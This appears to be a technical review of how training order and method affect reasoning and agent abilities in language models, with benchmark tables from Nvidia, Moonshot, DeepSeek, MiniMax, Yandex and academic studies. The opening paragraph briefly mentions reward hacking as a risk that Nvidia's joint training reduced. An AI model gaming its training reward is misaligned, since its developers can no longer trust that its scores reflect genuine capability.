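Nvidia has also published almost the opposite recipe. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company trained its Nemotron 3 models on mathematics, science, programming, software engineering, search and general tool use simultaneously. It found this more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall than the separate stages it had used for earlier models. The paper's curves show reasoning and agent scores rising together during one run, but it gives no scores from a staged version of the same run. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning matched or beat heavy fine-tuning in every domain tested. This suggests that gains in some domains didn't cause large losses in others, but it doesn't show how staged reinforcement learning would have done.

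Yang and colleagues, by contrast, say that training one domain at a time rarely harms earlier domains and may improve them. Their model and Nemotron 3 Nano started from the same pretrained model, so the two models' scores are the nearest thing to a comparison of the two recipes. The table uses the figures in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and includes a similarly sized model from Alibaba.

| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano (simultaneous) | Nemotron-Cascade 2 (mostly sequential) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
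|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.1 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| HMMT February 2025, mathematics | 84.6 | 94.6 | 89.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, contest programming | 68.3 | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 38.8 | 50.2 | 69.2 |
| τ²-bench, customer service | 49.0 | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, terminal tasks | 8.5 | 21.1 | 40.5 |
| BFCL v4, function calls | 53.8 | 52.9 | 67.3 |

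Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores higher on every row but the last. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence for their method, but they also used different fine-tuning data, including millions of solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2, V3.2-Speciale and gpt-oss-120b. Since the model's AIME score hardly changed once fine-tuning was done, the data explains its lead in mathematics better than the order of the stages does.

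The comparison with Qwen is more useful for the separate-measurement claim. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores higher on all three contests, while Qwen scores higher on all four agent tests. This is a true cross-over, and it is less likely to be luck because it holds across seven tests. But "reasoning" may be too broad a name for Nemotron-Cascade 2's advantage, because Qwen leads 84.2 to 76.1 on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Yang and colleagues attribute Nemotron-Cascade 2's weaknesses to too little knowledge from pretraining and too little reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

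Nvidia's later reports suggest that the agent stages are separate largely for engineering reasons. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one joint stage for most environments, followed by a separate stage for software engineering and another for human preferences. Nvidia separated software engineering because attempts at those tasks are much slower and longer, and would hold up the shorter tasks in a joint run. Zhipu had a similar problem with GLM-5, and built a system for its agent stage in which some processors keep generating attempts while others update the model. A developer may therefore leave agent training until late because it is expensive and awkward to run, whether or not agents need prior training in reasoning.

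Two months after that report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combined software engineering, terminal use and search with mathematics, science and code in a single stage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also adds human preferences to the joint stage, then uses the result as a base for specialised teachers. But Nvidia still uses separate stages in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), also from October, which describes preference training and several stages of agent training. One of these agent stages raised the model's score on MCP-Atlas, a test of using outside software, from about 48 to 56.

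### A controlled comparison with chat and mathematics

Finished models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training order. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, although its main domains are chat and mathematics, with no agent tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each domain alone, on one domain after the other in both orders, and on both domains at once. Training made two passes through each domain's data. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a model trained to predict human preferences scored the chat responses.

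| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Both in every batch | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Both in every batch, with modular gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |

The chat score averages three tests, one of which runs from −100 to 100, so its points are not percentages.

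Forgetting was worse for chat than for mathematics. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the chat score by 6.9 points, from 47.9 to 41.0, while training on chat after mathematics lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3. Earlier training also impaired later learning, which Cai and colleagues call rigidity. A model trained on mathematics first ended up 9.6 points worse at chat than one trained only on chat. With the order reversed, the shortfall in mathematics was 0.9 points.

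Cai and colleagues explain rigidity in terms of entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mathematics training usually lowers entropy, so the model then makes less varied attempts in chat training, leaving fewer alternatives for reinforcement learning to compare. Chat training usually raises entropy, which helps the model explore in mathematics. They therefore recommend starting with domains that keep entropy high, which here means training on chat before mathematics.

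But the effects varied a good deal. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, mathematics training after chat reduced the chat score from 29.2 to −0.1, but when mathematics came first, chat reached 31.0. With Qwen, doubling the initial chat training before the usual amount of mathematics gave 61.6 and 47.2, close to the best single-domain scores. Order mattered most when Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third stage. Qwen scored 59.9 in mathematics after training on chat, mathematics and then instructions, but only 0.9 when mathematics came before chat. In the second case it still scored 35.3 on general questions, so it may have stopped giving mathematical answers in a form the checker accepted.

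Simply mixing the domains did no better than training in sequence. Cai and colleagues trace this to conflicts between gradients, the directions in which each domain's data would move the parameters. If g_i and g_j are the gradients for two domains and their inner product is negative, a step that helps one tends to harm the other. Gradient surgery then removes the conflicting part:

$$g_i' = g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j.$$

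For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, with a mathematics gradient of (2, 1) and a chat gradient of (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1. The formula changes the mathematics gradient to (1.5, 1.5), whose inner product with the chat gradient is zero, so a small step in that direction no longer harms chat. The procedure adjusts the chat gradient in the same way and adds the two results. Cai and colleagues do this separately within each component of the network, so that a conflict in one component doesn't alter the gradients in the others.

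This raised the mixed model's chat score from 38.0 to 50.6 and its mathematics score from 58.9 to 60.0. The same parameters could evidently support both skills, so much of the drop in scores came from how training combined the updates. Lower scores after mixed training are therefore poor evidence that two abilities compete for model capacity.

These numbers do not carry over directly to reasoning and agent tasks. Programs can often check the outcomes of agent tasks, as they can in mathematics, which might reduce conflict. But attempts at agent tasks are longer and contain a lot of text from outside the model, which might increase it. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) tests mixing agent environments with each other, but not with mathematics. Training one model on all the environments, rather than a separate model for each, lowered performance by 1.3% when observations were text and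 by 10.7% when they were images. The tasks were otherwise the same, so the form of the observations accounts for most of the larger loss.

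## Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2: agents with and without extended reasoning

Comparisons of training order don't show how well an agent works without reasoning at length. Some developers have trained agents that start acting almost immediately. Others have taken a model that normally reasons between tool calls and switched that reasoning off, or deleted it as the model worked. If agents do nearly as well without long reasoning, the dependence claim is somewhat less convincing, at least in its strong form.

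### Kimi K2's training in tool use

In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot designed it for agent work and gave it no long thinking phase. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company first taught it to use tools by imitation, and produced the examples as follows:

1. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, for fields such as financial trading and robot control.
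2. It created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools, and wrote tasks for each agent with a marking scheme.
3. A language model played the user while a simulator played the tools. The simulator kept track of what each call had changed and made some calls fail.
4. Another model marked each trajectory, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones.

For coding tasks Moonshot ran real programs and real tests instead of a simulation. The process yielded tens of thousands of examples.

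K2 then went through a joint reinforcement-learning stage with mathematics, science, logic puzzles such as Sudoku, contest programming and repairs to real software. This gave it plenty of training in reasoning, but it had little room to write the reasoning out because Moonshot limited the number of tokens for each type of task. Any attempt that exceeded the limit was cut off and penalised. Moonshot set these limits because long responses help with complex problems but often aren't worth the expense elsewhere.

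The training objective shows how the limit works. In the notation used for GRPO, with r̄ for the group's mean reward and λ for a positive constant, training minimises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(r_i-\bar r-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^2\right].$$

The squared term for an attempt is zero when the logarithm equals (r_i − r̄)/λ. Suppose λ is 1 and one attempt in four earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Training then pushes the successful attempt toward being about 2.1 times as likely as before, and each failure toward being about 22% less likely. A correct solution that runs over the limit loses its reward, so training usually makes it less likely too, and the model learns to be brief.

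K2's success as an agent is only weak evidence against the dependence claim, that an agent needs to be able to reason, because K2 seems to reason well even without extended thinking. In that mode it scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 66.1% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, but also 75.1% on GPQA Diamond and 49.5% on AIME 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model the company presented as a reasoning model, scored 44.6% on AIME 2024. The exams differ, so the comparison is rough, but K2 seems to have been about as good as o1-preview at contest mathematics.

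### Kimi K2 Thinking and later Kimi models

In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons between its tool calls. Pandaily's *Kimi releases K2 Thinking open source thinking model* reports Moonshot's claim that the model can run up to 300 cycles of tool calls in one session. In its tests, Moonshot let the model use up to 96,000 thinking tokens for AIME and GPQA and up to 128,000 for contest programming, according to its model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*.

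The table compares Moonshot's scores for K2 with the scores for K2 Thinking reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The last column is the share of K2's errors that disappeared in K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 49.5% | 94.5% | 89% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.1% | 84.5% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.3% | 61.1% | 26% |
| τ²-bench | 66.1% | 74.3% | 24% |
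| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | 71.3% | 16% |

The newer model made nearly 90% fewer errors than K2 in mathematics, but at most about 25% fewer on the three agent tests. Long reasoning probably explains most of the gain in mathematics. Its contribution to the agent scores is harder to determine, because the newer model presumably also had more agent training. The τ²-bench gain is also uncertain, because *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article on MiniMax-M2, reports a score of 70.3% for Kimi K2, which would halve the improvement.

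Moonshot built K2 as an agent first and added extended reasoning to the K2 line afterwards, which reverses OpenAI's order. This doesn't refute the claim that reasoners come before agents, because Moonshot already had a reasoning model, K1.5, and used it to help write K2's training examples.

Moonshot's later reports treat combining extended reasoning with tool use as normal. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists K2 Thinking among recent models that alternate between reasoning and actions over long sequences.

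### DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on and off

Two releases from one company differ in more than their reasoning. The appendix to *DeepSeek-V3.2* provides a cleaner comparison, using the same parameters with long reasoning switched off and on. The last column below is the non-thinking score as a share of the thinking score.

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
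| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1% | 73.1% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.9% | 70.2% | 98% |
| τ²-bench | 77.2% | 80.3% | 96% |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6% | 45.9% | 84% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.1% | 46.4% | 80% |
| Tool-Decathlon | 25.6% | 35.2% | 73% |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5% | 38.0% | 70% |

DeepSeek calls the non-thinking mode "slightly worse" but "still competitive". That is fair for software repair and customer service, where the model lost almost nothing, but too generous for the last four tests, where it lost between 16% and 30% of its score.

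Those four tests also have the lowest scores, so long reasoning may matter more when an agent task is hard or the tools are unfamiliar. Scores on SWE-bench Verified may have stayed steady simply because the benchmark is insensitive to changes of this kind. DeepSeek also ran V3.2 on it inside other agent programs, and the results stayed between 72% and 74%.

Some of the gains from thinking might have been larger with a longer context window. DeepSeek found that V3.2 often checked its own work repeatedly until the text exceeded the model's 128,000-token limit, especially in parts of MCP-Mark.

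Even so, agent training seems to have mattered more than whether thinking was on. With thinking off, V3.2 still beat the best other open model on each of MCP-Universe, MCP-Mark and Tool-Decathlon by 2 to 8 points, although those models were reasoning between tool calls. One of them, K2 Thinking, scores slightly higher on AIME 2025 than V3.2 does with thinking on, so stronger reasoning evidently did not make it better at using outside software. DeepSeek ran these tests partly in its own environment, which may have favored its own model.

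### Reasoning that doesn't appear on the page

Switching thinking off removes a long written passage, but the model can still reason in other ways, so V3.2's scores don't show that software repair needs hardly any reasoning. Some of the work of choosing the next tool call can happen without words, in the computation the model does before each token, which in K2 passes through 61 layers. As with DeepSeek-V4, the agent can also work through a problem in its tool calls. A low score with thinking off would be fairly good evidence that a task needs written reasoning, but a high score doesn't show that it needs none.

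Skills a model learns while thinking at length may also help it when it answers briefly. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on an open model for agent work on consumer hardware, offers some support for this. The model has four reasoning strengths (low, medium, high and xhigh), which Meta trained together during reinforcement learning. Meta divided the attempts at each prompt into subgroups and penalised length according to each subgroup's assigned strength.

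Training on all four did not harm performance at the higher strengths, and it kept reasoning at those strengths from growing needlessly long. But it left fewer high-strength attempts in each step. Meta says these attempts "primarily drive capability acquisition" and that the gains then spread to the lower strengths, so it reserved some prompts for the higher strengths alone.

If Meta is right, an agent running at low strength depends partly on the long reasoning it did in training. V3.2's non-thinking mode may have benefited in the same way, since it shares its parameters with the thinking mode. The dependence claim would then still hold for training, even when the finished agent writes almost no reasoning. However, Meta's report includes no experiment that isolates the effect.

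Meta makes high strength the default for agentic tasks because, in its judgement, the model has to plan a series of tool calls, interpret the results and backtrack when necessary. The report's main scorecard gives results only at high strength, so it doesn't show how much worse the agent would be at low strength.

### Which reasoning a model gets to keep

An agent that reasons between tool calls soon accumulates many pages of thought, and its developer has to decide how much of this to leave in the text. DeepSeek-R1 discarded its reasoning as soon as a second round of messages arrived. Applied to an agent, that rule forces the model to think the whole problem through again after every tool call. For V3.2, DeepSeek changed the rule so that reasoning survives tool results and disappears only when the user sends a new message. An invented example shows the effect:

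1. A user asks why a program prints the wrong dates. The model suspects the time zone and opens the settings file.
2. The file's contents arrive. The earlier reasoning is still in the text, so the model can rule out its first suspicion and open a second file, where it finds the fault.
3. The user then asks for a test that would have caught the fault. The surrounding software now deletes the reasoning but keeps the tool calls and their results. The model can see which files it opened, but it no longer has its notes on why.

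Zhipu's GLM-5 also thinks between tool calls (interleaved thinking), but in coding work it keeps its reasoning even after the user sends a new message (preserved thinking). Users can switch thinking on or off for each turn of the conversation (turn-level thinking).

Some agent programs, such as Roo Code and Terminus, present tool results to the model as user messages. Under DeepSeek's rule, each result can then erase the earlier reasoning, so DeepSeek recommends the non-thinking mode for these programs.

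### MiniMax-M2 without its earlier reasoning

The Chinese company MiniMax ran into a similar problem within days of launching its model M2. Many applications did not pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, partly because a widely used OpenAI interface didn't support this. *Interleaved Thinking Unlocks Reliable MiniMax-M2 Agentic Capability* (MiniMax, 2025) reports the model's scores with its earlier reasoning kept and with it discarded.

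| Benchmark | Kept | Discarded | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp, difficult web searches | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA, questions for a general assistant | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The model did worse on all five when it lost its reasoning, but its performance fell by far the least on software repair. A likely explanation is that a half-finished repair leaves traces in the files, which the model can reread. In a long search, the model's reasoning may have been the only record of which possibilities it had ruled out.

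The 23-point drop calls for some caution. *Open-Weights Coding Leader* reports 77.2% for M2 on τ²-bench and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 76.9%, both about ten points below MiniMax's figure. MiniMax may have reported only one section of the test, and V3.2's scores range from 63.8% on the airline section to 96.2% on the telecom section. MiniMax also doesn't give the number of runs.

MiniMax concludes that interleaved thinking is "essential" for agents. Its comparison can't establish this, because M2 could reason at every step in both conditions. In one of them, M2 lost the record of its earlier thoughts, and its performance dropped. The drop might mean that agents need such a record, or only that M2 had learned to rely on one. A model trained without the record might do better than M2 does when the record is removed.

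V3.2's score on τ²-bench gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In this benchmark a simulated customer keeps sending messages, and under DeepSeek's rule each new message deletes the model's reasoning so far. V3.2 still scored 80.3%. An agent can apparently do this kind of work well while repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning, if its developer has prepared it for that. The conditions don't match exactly, because V3.2 keeps its reasoning from one tool result to the next until the customer writes again.

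Deleting text can even help an agent, if having room to continue outweighs losing the record of what it has done. On BrowseComp, more than 20% of V3.2's attempts exceeded the model's context limit. When DeepSeek cleared the whole tool-call history each time the text filled 80% of the context window, the score rose from 51.4% to 67.6%.

An experiment with two copies of one model could test whether agents need their earlier reasoning or have only been trained to rely on it. A developer would train one copy with its reasoning kept and the other with its reasoning deleted, then test each copy both ways. If both copies did better with the reasoning kept, the reasoning itself would be useful. If each copy did best under the conditions it was trained in, M2's drop in performance without its reasoning would be weak evidence of what agents need.

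Moonshot AI's newest model, K3, also appears to depend on its earlier thinking. handyai's *Model Drop* notes that the company lists "sensitivity to thinking history" among the model's limitations. K3 can't provide a comparison like V3.2's because its thinking is always on, as SemiAnalysis reports from the model card. *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, says that thinking is set to maximum effort by default, with lower settings to follow. All the results in the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, are for maximum effort.

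## Alice AI and other tests of transfer between reasoning and agent tasks

If reasoning and acting were a single ability, training either one should improve both. rStar2-Agent fits this prediction poorly, since training it on mathematics with Python improved its performance on science questions but not on function calling. Other groups have tested the prediction more directly, some by training reasoning and measuring performance on agent tasks, others by training on agent tasks and measuring reasoning.

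### From reasoning to agent tasks: Alice AI

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model from the Russian company Yandex with 80 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. Pretraining started with 17.5 trillion tokens of general text, continued with two stages that lengthened the text the model could handle, and ended with 280 billion tokens of long reasoning and agent trajectories. Because a base model continues text but can't yet work as an agent, Yandex gives every base model it compares the same "cold start", a round of training to imitate agent examples, before testing it.

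Its comparison went as follows:

1. Yandex took an early version of its model through the reasoning stage without any tool-use data.
2. It gave the cold start to this checkpoint and to a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which also uses about 3 billion parameters per token.
3. On most agent benchmarks, Yandex's checkpoint did substantially worse than Qwen.
4. Yandex then added tool-use data to pretraining. Some of it was ordinary text about multistep procedures, converted into tool calls, and some came from synthetic environments. The gap narrowed substantially, and on some tasks the model matched or beat Qwen.

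Yandex concludes that reasoning alone is not enough for agents. It publishes no scores for the comparison behind this conclusion and describes the size of the difference only with the word "substantially".

The comparison with Qwen is weak evidence because the two models differ in architecture and pretraining data, and Qwen may also have been trained on agent trajectories. If so, the result mostly confirms that agent data helps with agent tasks. Step 4 is better evidence because it compares versions of Yandex's own model, though it isn't clear that Yandex kept everything else the same.

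Even at face value, the result supports only one of the ladder's claims. It fits the separate-production claim, which predicts that a checkpoint could have practised long reasoning and still be a poor agent. It doesn't test the dependence claim. Reasoning may still be necessary for agents even if it isn't sufficient, and Yandex didn't test a version with tool data and no reasoning data.

Yandex did test its final recipe before and after the last stage, with the same cold start each time.

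| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, function calls | 67.8% | 69.2% | +1.4 |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | 26.7% | 29.2% | +2.5 |
| τ²-bench, customer service | 69.1% | 73.8% | +4.7 |
| DeepPlanning, travel | 15.8% | 20.8% | +5.0 |
| VitaBench, everyday services | 15.7% | 23.6% | +7.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 31.0% | 54.2% | +23.2 |

Because this version of the stage mixed reasoning with agent trajectories, either could have produced the gains. Yandex's other results give some support to each explanation. After a cold start, the stage added only 3.8 points on the HMMT mathematics contest and 6.6 on Codeforces problems. Better reasoning would be unlikely to add 23 points in software repair but so little in contests, which suggests that the agent data produced much of the software gain. But when Yandex tested adding software-engineering data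 by itself, its software score rose by only 3 points. Reasoning could therefore still account for much of the gain, although the experiments may have differed too much in scale to subtract one result from the other.

Yandex also found that reinforcement learning was more stable and reached higher performance when pretraining included agent data. It again gives no figures, but the finding is plausible because a model that has never seen a tool call will rarely complete an agent task by chance.

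### From a household game to mathematics and science

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from agent tasks to reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model that already reasoned well, in ALFWorld, a text game in which the player moves around a house doing chores, such as cleaning a cloth and putting it in a cabinet. They then tested it on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500 and the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

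They compared three kinds of training:

- In imitation, the model learned to reproduce an expert's next action in 10,240 situations from successful games.
- In plain reinforcement learning, the model started from the imitation checkpoint and continued with GRPO.
- In critical training, the original model saw a situation and two candidate actions in random order, one from the expert and one that the model itself had suggested earlier. It reasoned about them and chose. The expert's action earned a reward of 1, and a different but permitted action earned 0.1. An answer in the wrong format cost 0.5. The reasoning itself earned nothing.

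| Version | ALFWorld | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told to think step by step | 50.00% | 86.93% | 51.52% |
| Imitation | 85.71% | 87.00% | 44.61% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.28% | 87.07% | 52.36% |
| Critical training alone | 62.14% | 87.73% | 53.37% |

The third row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a single ability. The model's success at chores rose by 44 points, while its scores in mathematics and science barely moved. It had limited room to improve on MATH-500, but plenty on GPQA Diamond. However, the training may have taught the model little beyond the commands and habits of one game, so the result shows that a particular agent skill can improve without reasoning also improving, but not whether agency in general can.

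Liu and colleagues emphasise the last row and take it as a sign that agent training can improve general reasoning. The gains over the original model are 0.80 and 1.85 points, or about four questions on each test. Standard deviations across three test runs were as high as 1.89 points. Those runs all used the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with retraining. It's safer to conclude that critical training didn't harm general reasoning.

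Imitation lowered the science score by 6.91 points, which the researchers call "reasoning collapse". In their example, a physics question about gamma rays, the critically trained model answered correctly in 10,669 characters, while the imitation model wrote 37,924 characters, contradicted itself and guessed wrong. But "collapse" seems too strong, because imitation did not change the mathematics score, and further reinforcement learning in the same game returned the science score to its starting level. The game teaches no physics, so the model had presumably kept its scientific ability but lost some of its skill in using it.

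The experiments also give some idea of how much reasoning helps an agent. In one game, an imitation-trained model failed to put a cloth in a cabinet and repeated the same command more than 30 times. A model that had gone through critical training, imitation and reinforcement learning made a similar mistake with a spoon, but then worked out that it was still at the sink and had to go to the table first.

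The average benefit of reasoning was smaller. On 400 new pairs of actions, the critically trained model chose the expert's action 86.50% of the time when it reasoned first and 80.75% of the time when it chose immediately. The original model did so about 45% of the time either way, so most of the improvement in judgement remained without written reasoning. Dropping the instruction to reason during critical training also made little difference to the fully trained model in ALFWorld, but in ScienceWorld, a game of simulated experiments, it lowered the final score from 34.63 to 28.12. Long reasoning also mattered far more for DeepSeek-V3.2 on some agent tasks than on others.

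### Games added to mathematics

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, combined the two kinds of practice. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, and gave one copy 100 updates of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Two other copies trained on the same mathematics plus three games played one move at a time: Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), Sudoku and Minesweeper. One of these copies was rewarded only for winning, and the other was rewarded for each move.

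To score single moves, the researchers used programs that can solve the games. A move that the solver would also choose earns +1, any other legal move usually earns 0, and an illegal one earns −1. In Sokoban, the solver searches for the shortest solution. If D(s) is the number of moves still needed from position s, a move to position s′ earns +1 when

$$D(s') = D(s) - 1.$$

At each position the model proposes four moves, and the training procedure compares their rewards, much as GRPO does with whole attempts. The game then continues with one of the best moves. A blunder no longer gets the same credit as the rest of a winning attempt. However, the method needs a solver, which most agent tasks don't have.

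The researchers tested every version on seven reasoning benchmarks, on ALFWorld, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description.

| Training | Reasoning average | ALFWorld success | WebShop partial credit | WebShop full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.47% | 1.34% | 8.33% | 0.93% |
| Mathematics | 49.34% | 11.64% | 21.79% | 0.47% |
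| Mathematics and games, reward for winning | 51.32% | 11.04% | 32.76% | 0.60% |
| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | 52.75% | 16.12% | 42.01% | 1.33% |

Training on mathematics alone raised ALFWorld success by about 10 points and WebShop partial credit by 13, although it included no agent tasks. This is the best evidence among these results that reasoning practice can help an agent.

Part of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish a response and put the result in the required form. Before training, it scored 6.97% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Mathematics training would teach it to do so, which would help on almost any test, including a game that accepts only certain commands. Full success in WebShop also stayed around 1% throughout, so the better versions got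 closer to making the right purchase but hardly ever did.

Adding games helped in some respects, but how much depended on the reward. With a reward only for winning, adding games did not improve the ALFWorld score. With a reward for each move, both agent scores rose. Yuan and colleagues matched only the number of responses at the first move of each game, not the total computation, so extra practice may account for some of the difference.

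The games also seem to have helped reasoning: the average rose 3.4 points compared with training on mathematics alone. About 2 of those points come from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems that the researchers ran only once. It's also debatable whether these games count as agent practice, since Moonshot AI put Sudoku among the logic puzzles when it trained Kimi K2 to reason.

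The same group also tested transfer between agent tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on the airline and retail sections of τ²-bench, using a stronger model's actions in place of a solver. The success rate rose from 26.1% to 46.4% on unseen airline tasks and from 41.5% to 55.3% on unseen retail tasks. On telecom tasks, which were not in the training data, it rose only from 20.2% to 22.5%. Ordinary GRPO on the same two sections lowered the telecom score to 13.5%.

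If skill at one service desk barely transfers to another, a failure to transfer from mathematics to service desks is weak evidence of a boundary specifically between reasoning and agency. DeepSeek's claim that V3.2 generalises to unseen environments seems more optimistic, but DeepSeek trained it in a far wider range of environments. Yandex likewise found that synthetic tasks in new fields helped more than additional tasks in fields already covered in training.

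### Why imitation transfers less

Imitation lowered the household agent's science score, and reinforcement learning brought it back up. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in a survey of more than 20 reasoning models. To rule out other causes, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 math problems. One copy used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The others imitated a larger Qwen model's correct solutions, with or without long thinking.

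| Version | Mathematics average | GPQA Diamond | ACPBench, planning | IFEval, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 42.6% | 10.7% | 69.2% |
| Imitation, long thinking | 49.8% | 55.9% | 68.6% | 42.3% |
| Imitation, no long thinking | 32.3% | 48.7% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 57.7% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

ACPBench is the closest test here to an agent task, though the model only answers questions about actions and plans and never carries them out. All three versions improved greatly on it, and imitation did slightly better than the rest. The version that imitated solutions without long thinking gained 59 points in planning but fewer than 5 in mathematics, so the base model's low planning score probably reflects trouble with the format more than an inability to plan.

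The researchers also summarise transfer with an index that divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. For other reasoning tasks, the index is 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 741.5 for imitation without long thinking. The second figure is higher mainly because imitation without long thinking produced such a small gain in mathematics, so the plain scores are more informative.

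The last column shows that both imitation models lost about 27 points at following instructions, while reinforcement learning preserved the skill. That loss could matter a good deal to an agent, which has to follow a user's constraints over many steps.

Imitation pushes the model hard towards text it would almost never have written. It minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the teacher's next token, so the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 6.9 when p is 0.001. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, where a token with a p of 0.001 would turn up about one time in a thousand, so training mostly strengthens or weakens behaviours the model already has.

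Huan and colleagues measured the difference as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. On MATH-500, it was 0.372 for imitation without long thinking and 0.084 for reinforcement learning. On the instruction-following test, which is unlike anything in the training data, it was 0.283 and 0.019, respectively. In a task to write a resignation email, 158 tokens differed in rank from the base model's for an imitation-trained model, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm", compared with 14 for the reinforcement-learning model.

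But staying close to the base model doesn't guarantee transfer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The researchers suspect that training mainly changes which strategy a model picks. Across 16 responses to each of 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. About 13% of the responses after training used a strategy that was absent from the 16 earlier responses to the same question, though 16 samples are too few to show that the strategy was new to the model.

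They build a theory on this observation. Suppose that a model first chooses a strategy for a problem x and then carries it out. Let M be the strategies that work for x, and S the ones that received the most support from related training problems. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, the trained model chooses a working strategy with probability

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(M\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M\mid x)}{\pi_0(S\mid x)},$$

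where π₀ is the base model's probability. In words, training discards every strategy outside S and keeps the base model's relative preferences among the rest.

An invented household task shows how reasoning training can help or hurt an agent. Suppose the base model plans everything in advance 40% of the time, takes one step and looks at the result 40% of the time, and guesses 20% of the time, and only the step-by-step approach works. If mathematics training with Python supported planning and step-by-step checking equally but didn't support guessing, the model would choose the working approach 40/80, or 50%, of the time. If training without tools supported only planning in advance, that chance would fall from 40% to zero. Imitation is riskier under the same theory because it supports only the strategies the teacher happened to demonstrate, while reinforcement learning supports every strategy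 that solves the training problems.

This would explain Yandex's poor agent results without tool data, but Cheng and colleagues didn't apply the theory to agents, and its mathematics assumes a much simpler model than any in use. Their results also include an exception, in which their imitation-trained Qwen model beat the reinforcement-learning versions on GPQA Diamond. Huan and colleagues found the reverse with the same base model, so the advantage of reinforcement learning on that test is evidently not very reliable.

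The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the starting model. Base models that were still bad at giving usable answers gained the most. Qwen3-8B already reasoned well, and training that made it much better at agent tasks barely improved its mathematics and science. Some of the apparent transfer between reasoning and agent tasks is therefore probably just models learning to give usable answers. The table below shows effects in percentage points, comparing each model with itself before the named training, except in the row for Yandex's comparison with Qwen.

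| Source task | Target task | Effect | Parameters | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning data without tools | Most agent benchmarks | Substantially below Qwen; no scores | 80 billion (3 billion active) | *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* |
| Reasoning and agent data together | SWE-bench Verified | +23.2 | 80 billion (3 billion active) | *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* |
| ALFWorld, imitation | GPQA Diamond | −6.91 | 8 billion | Liu and colleagues |
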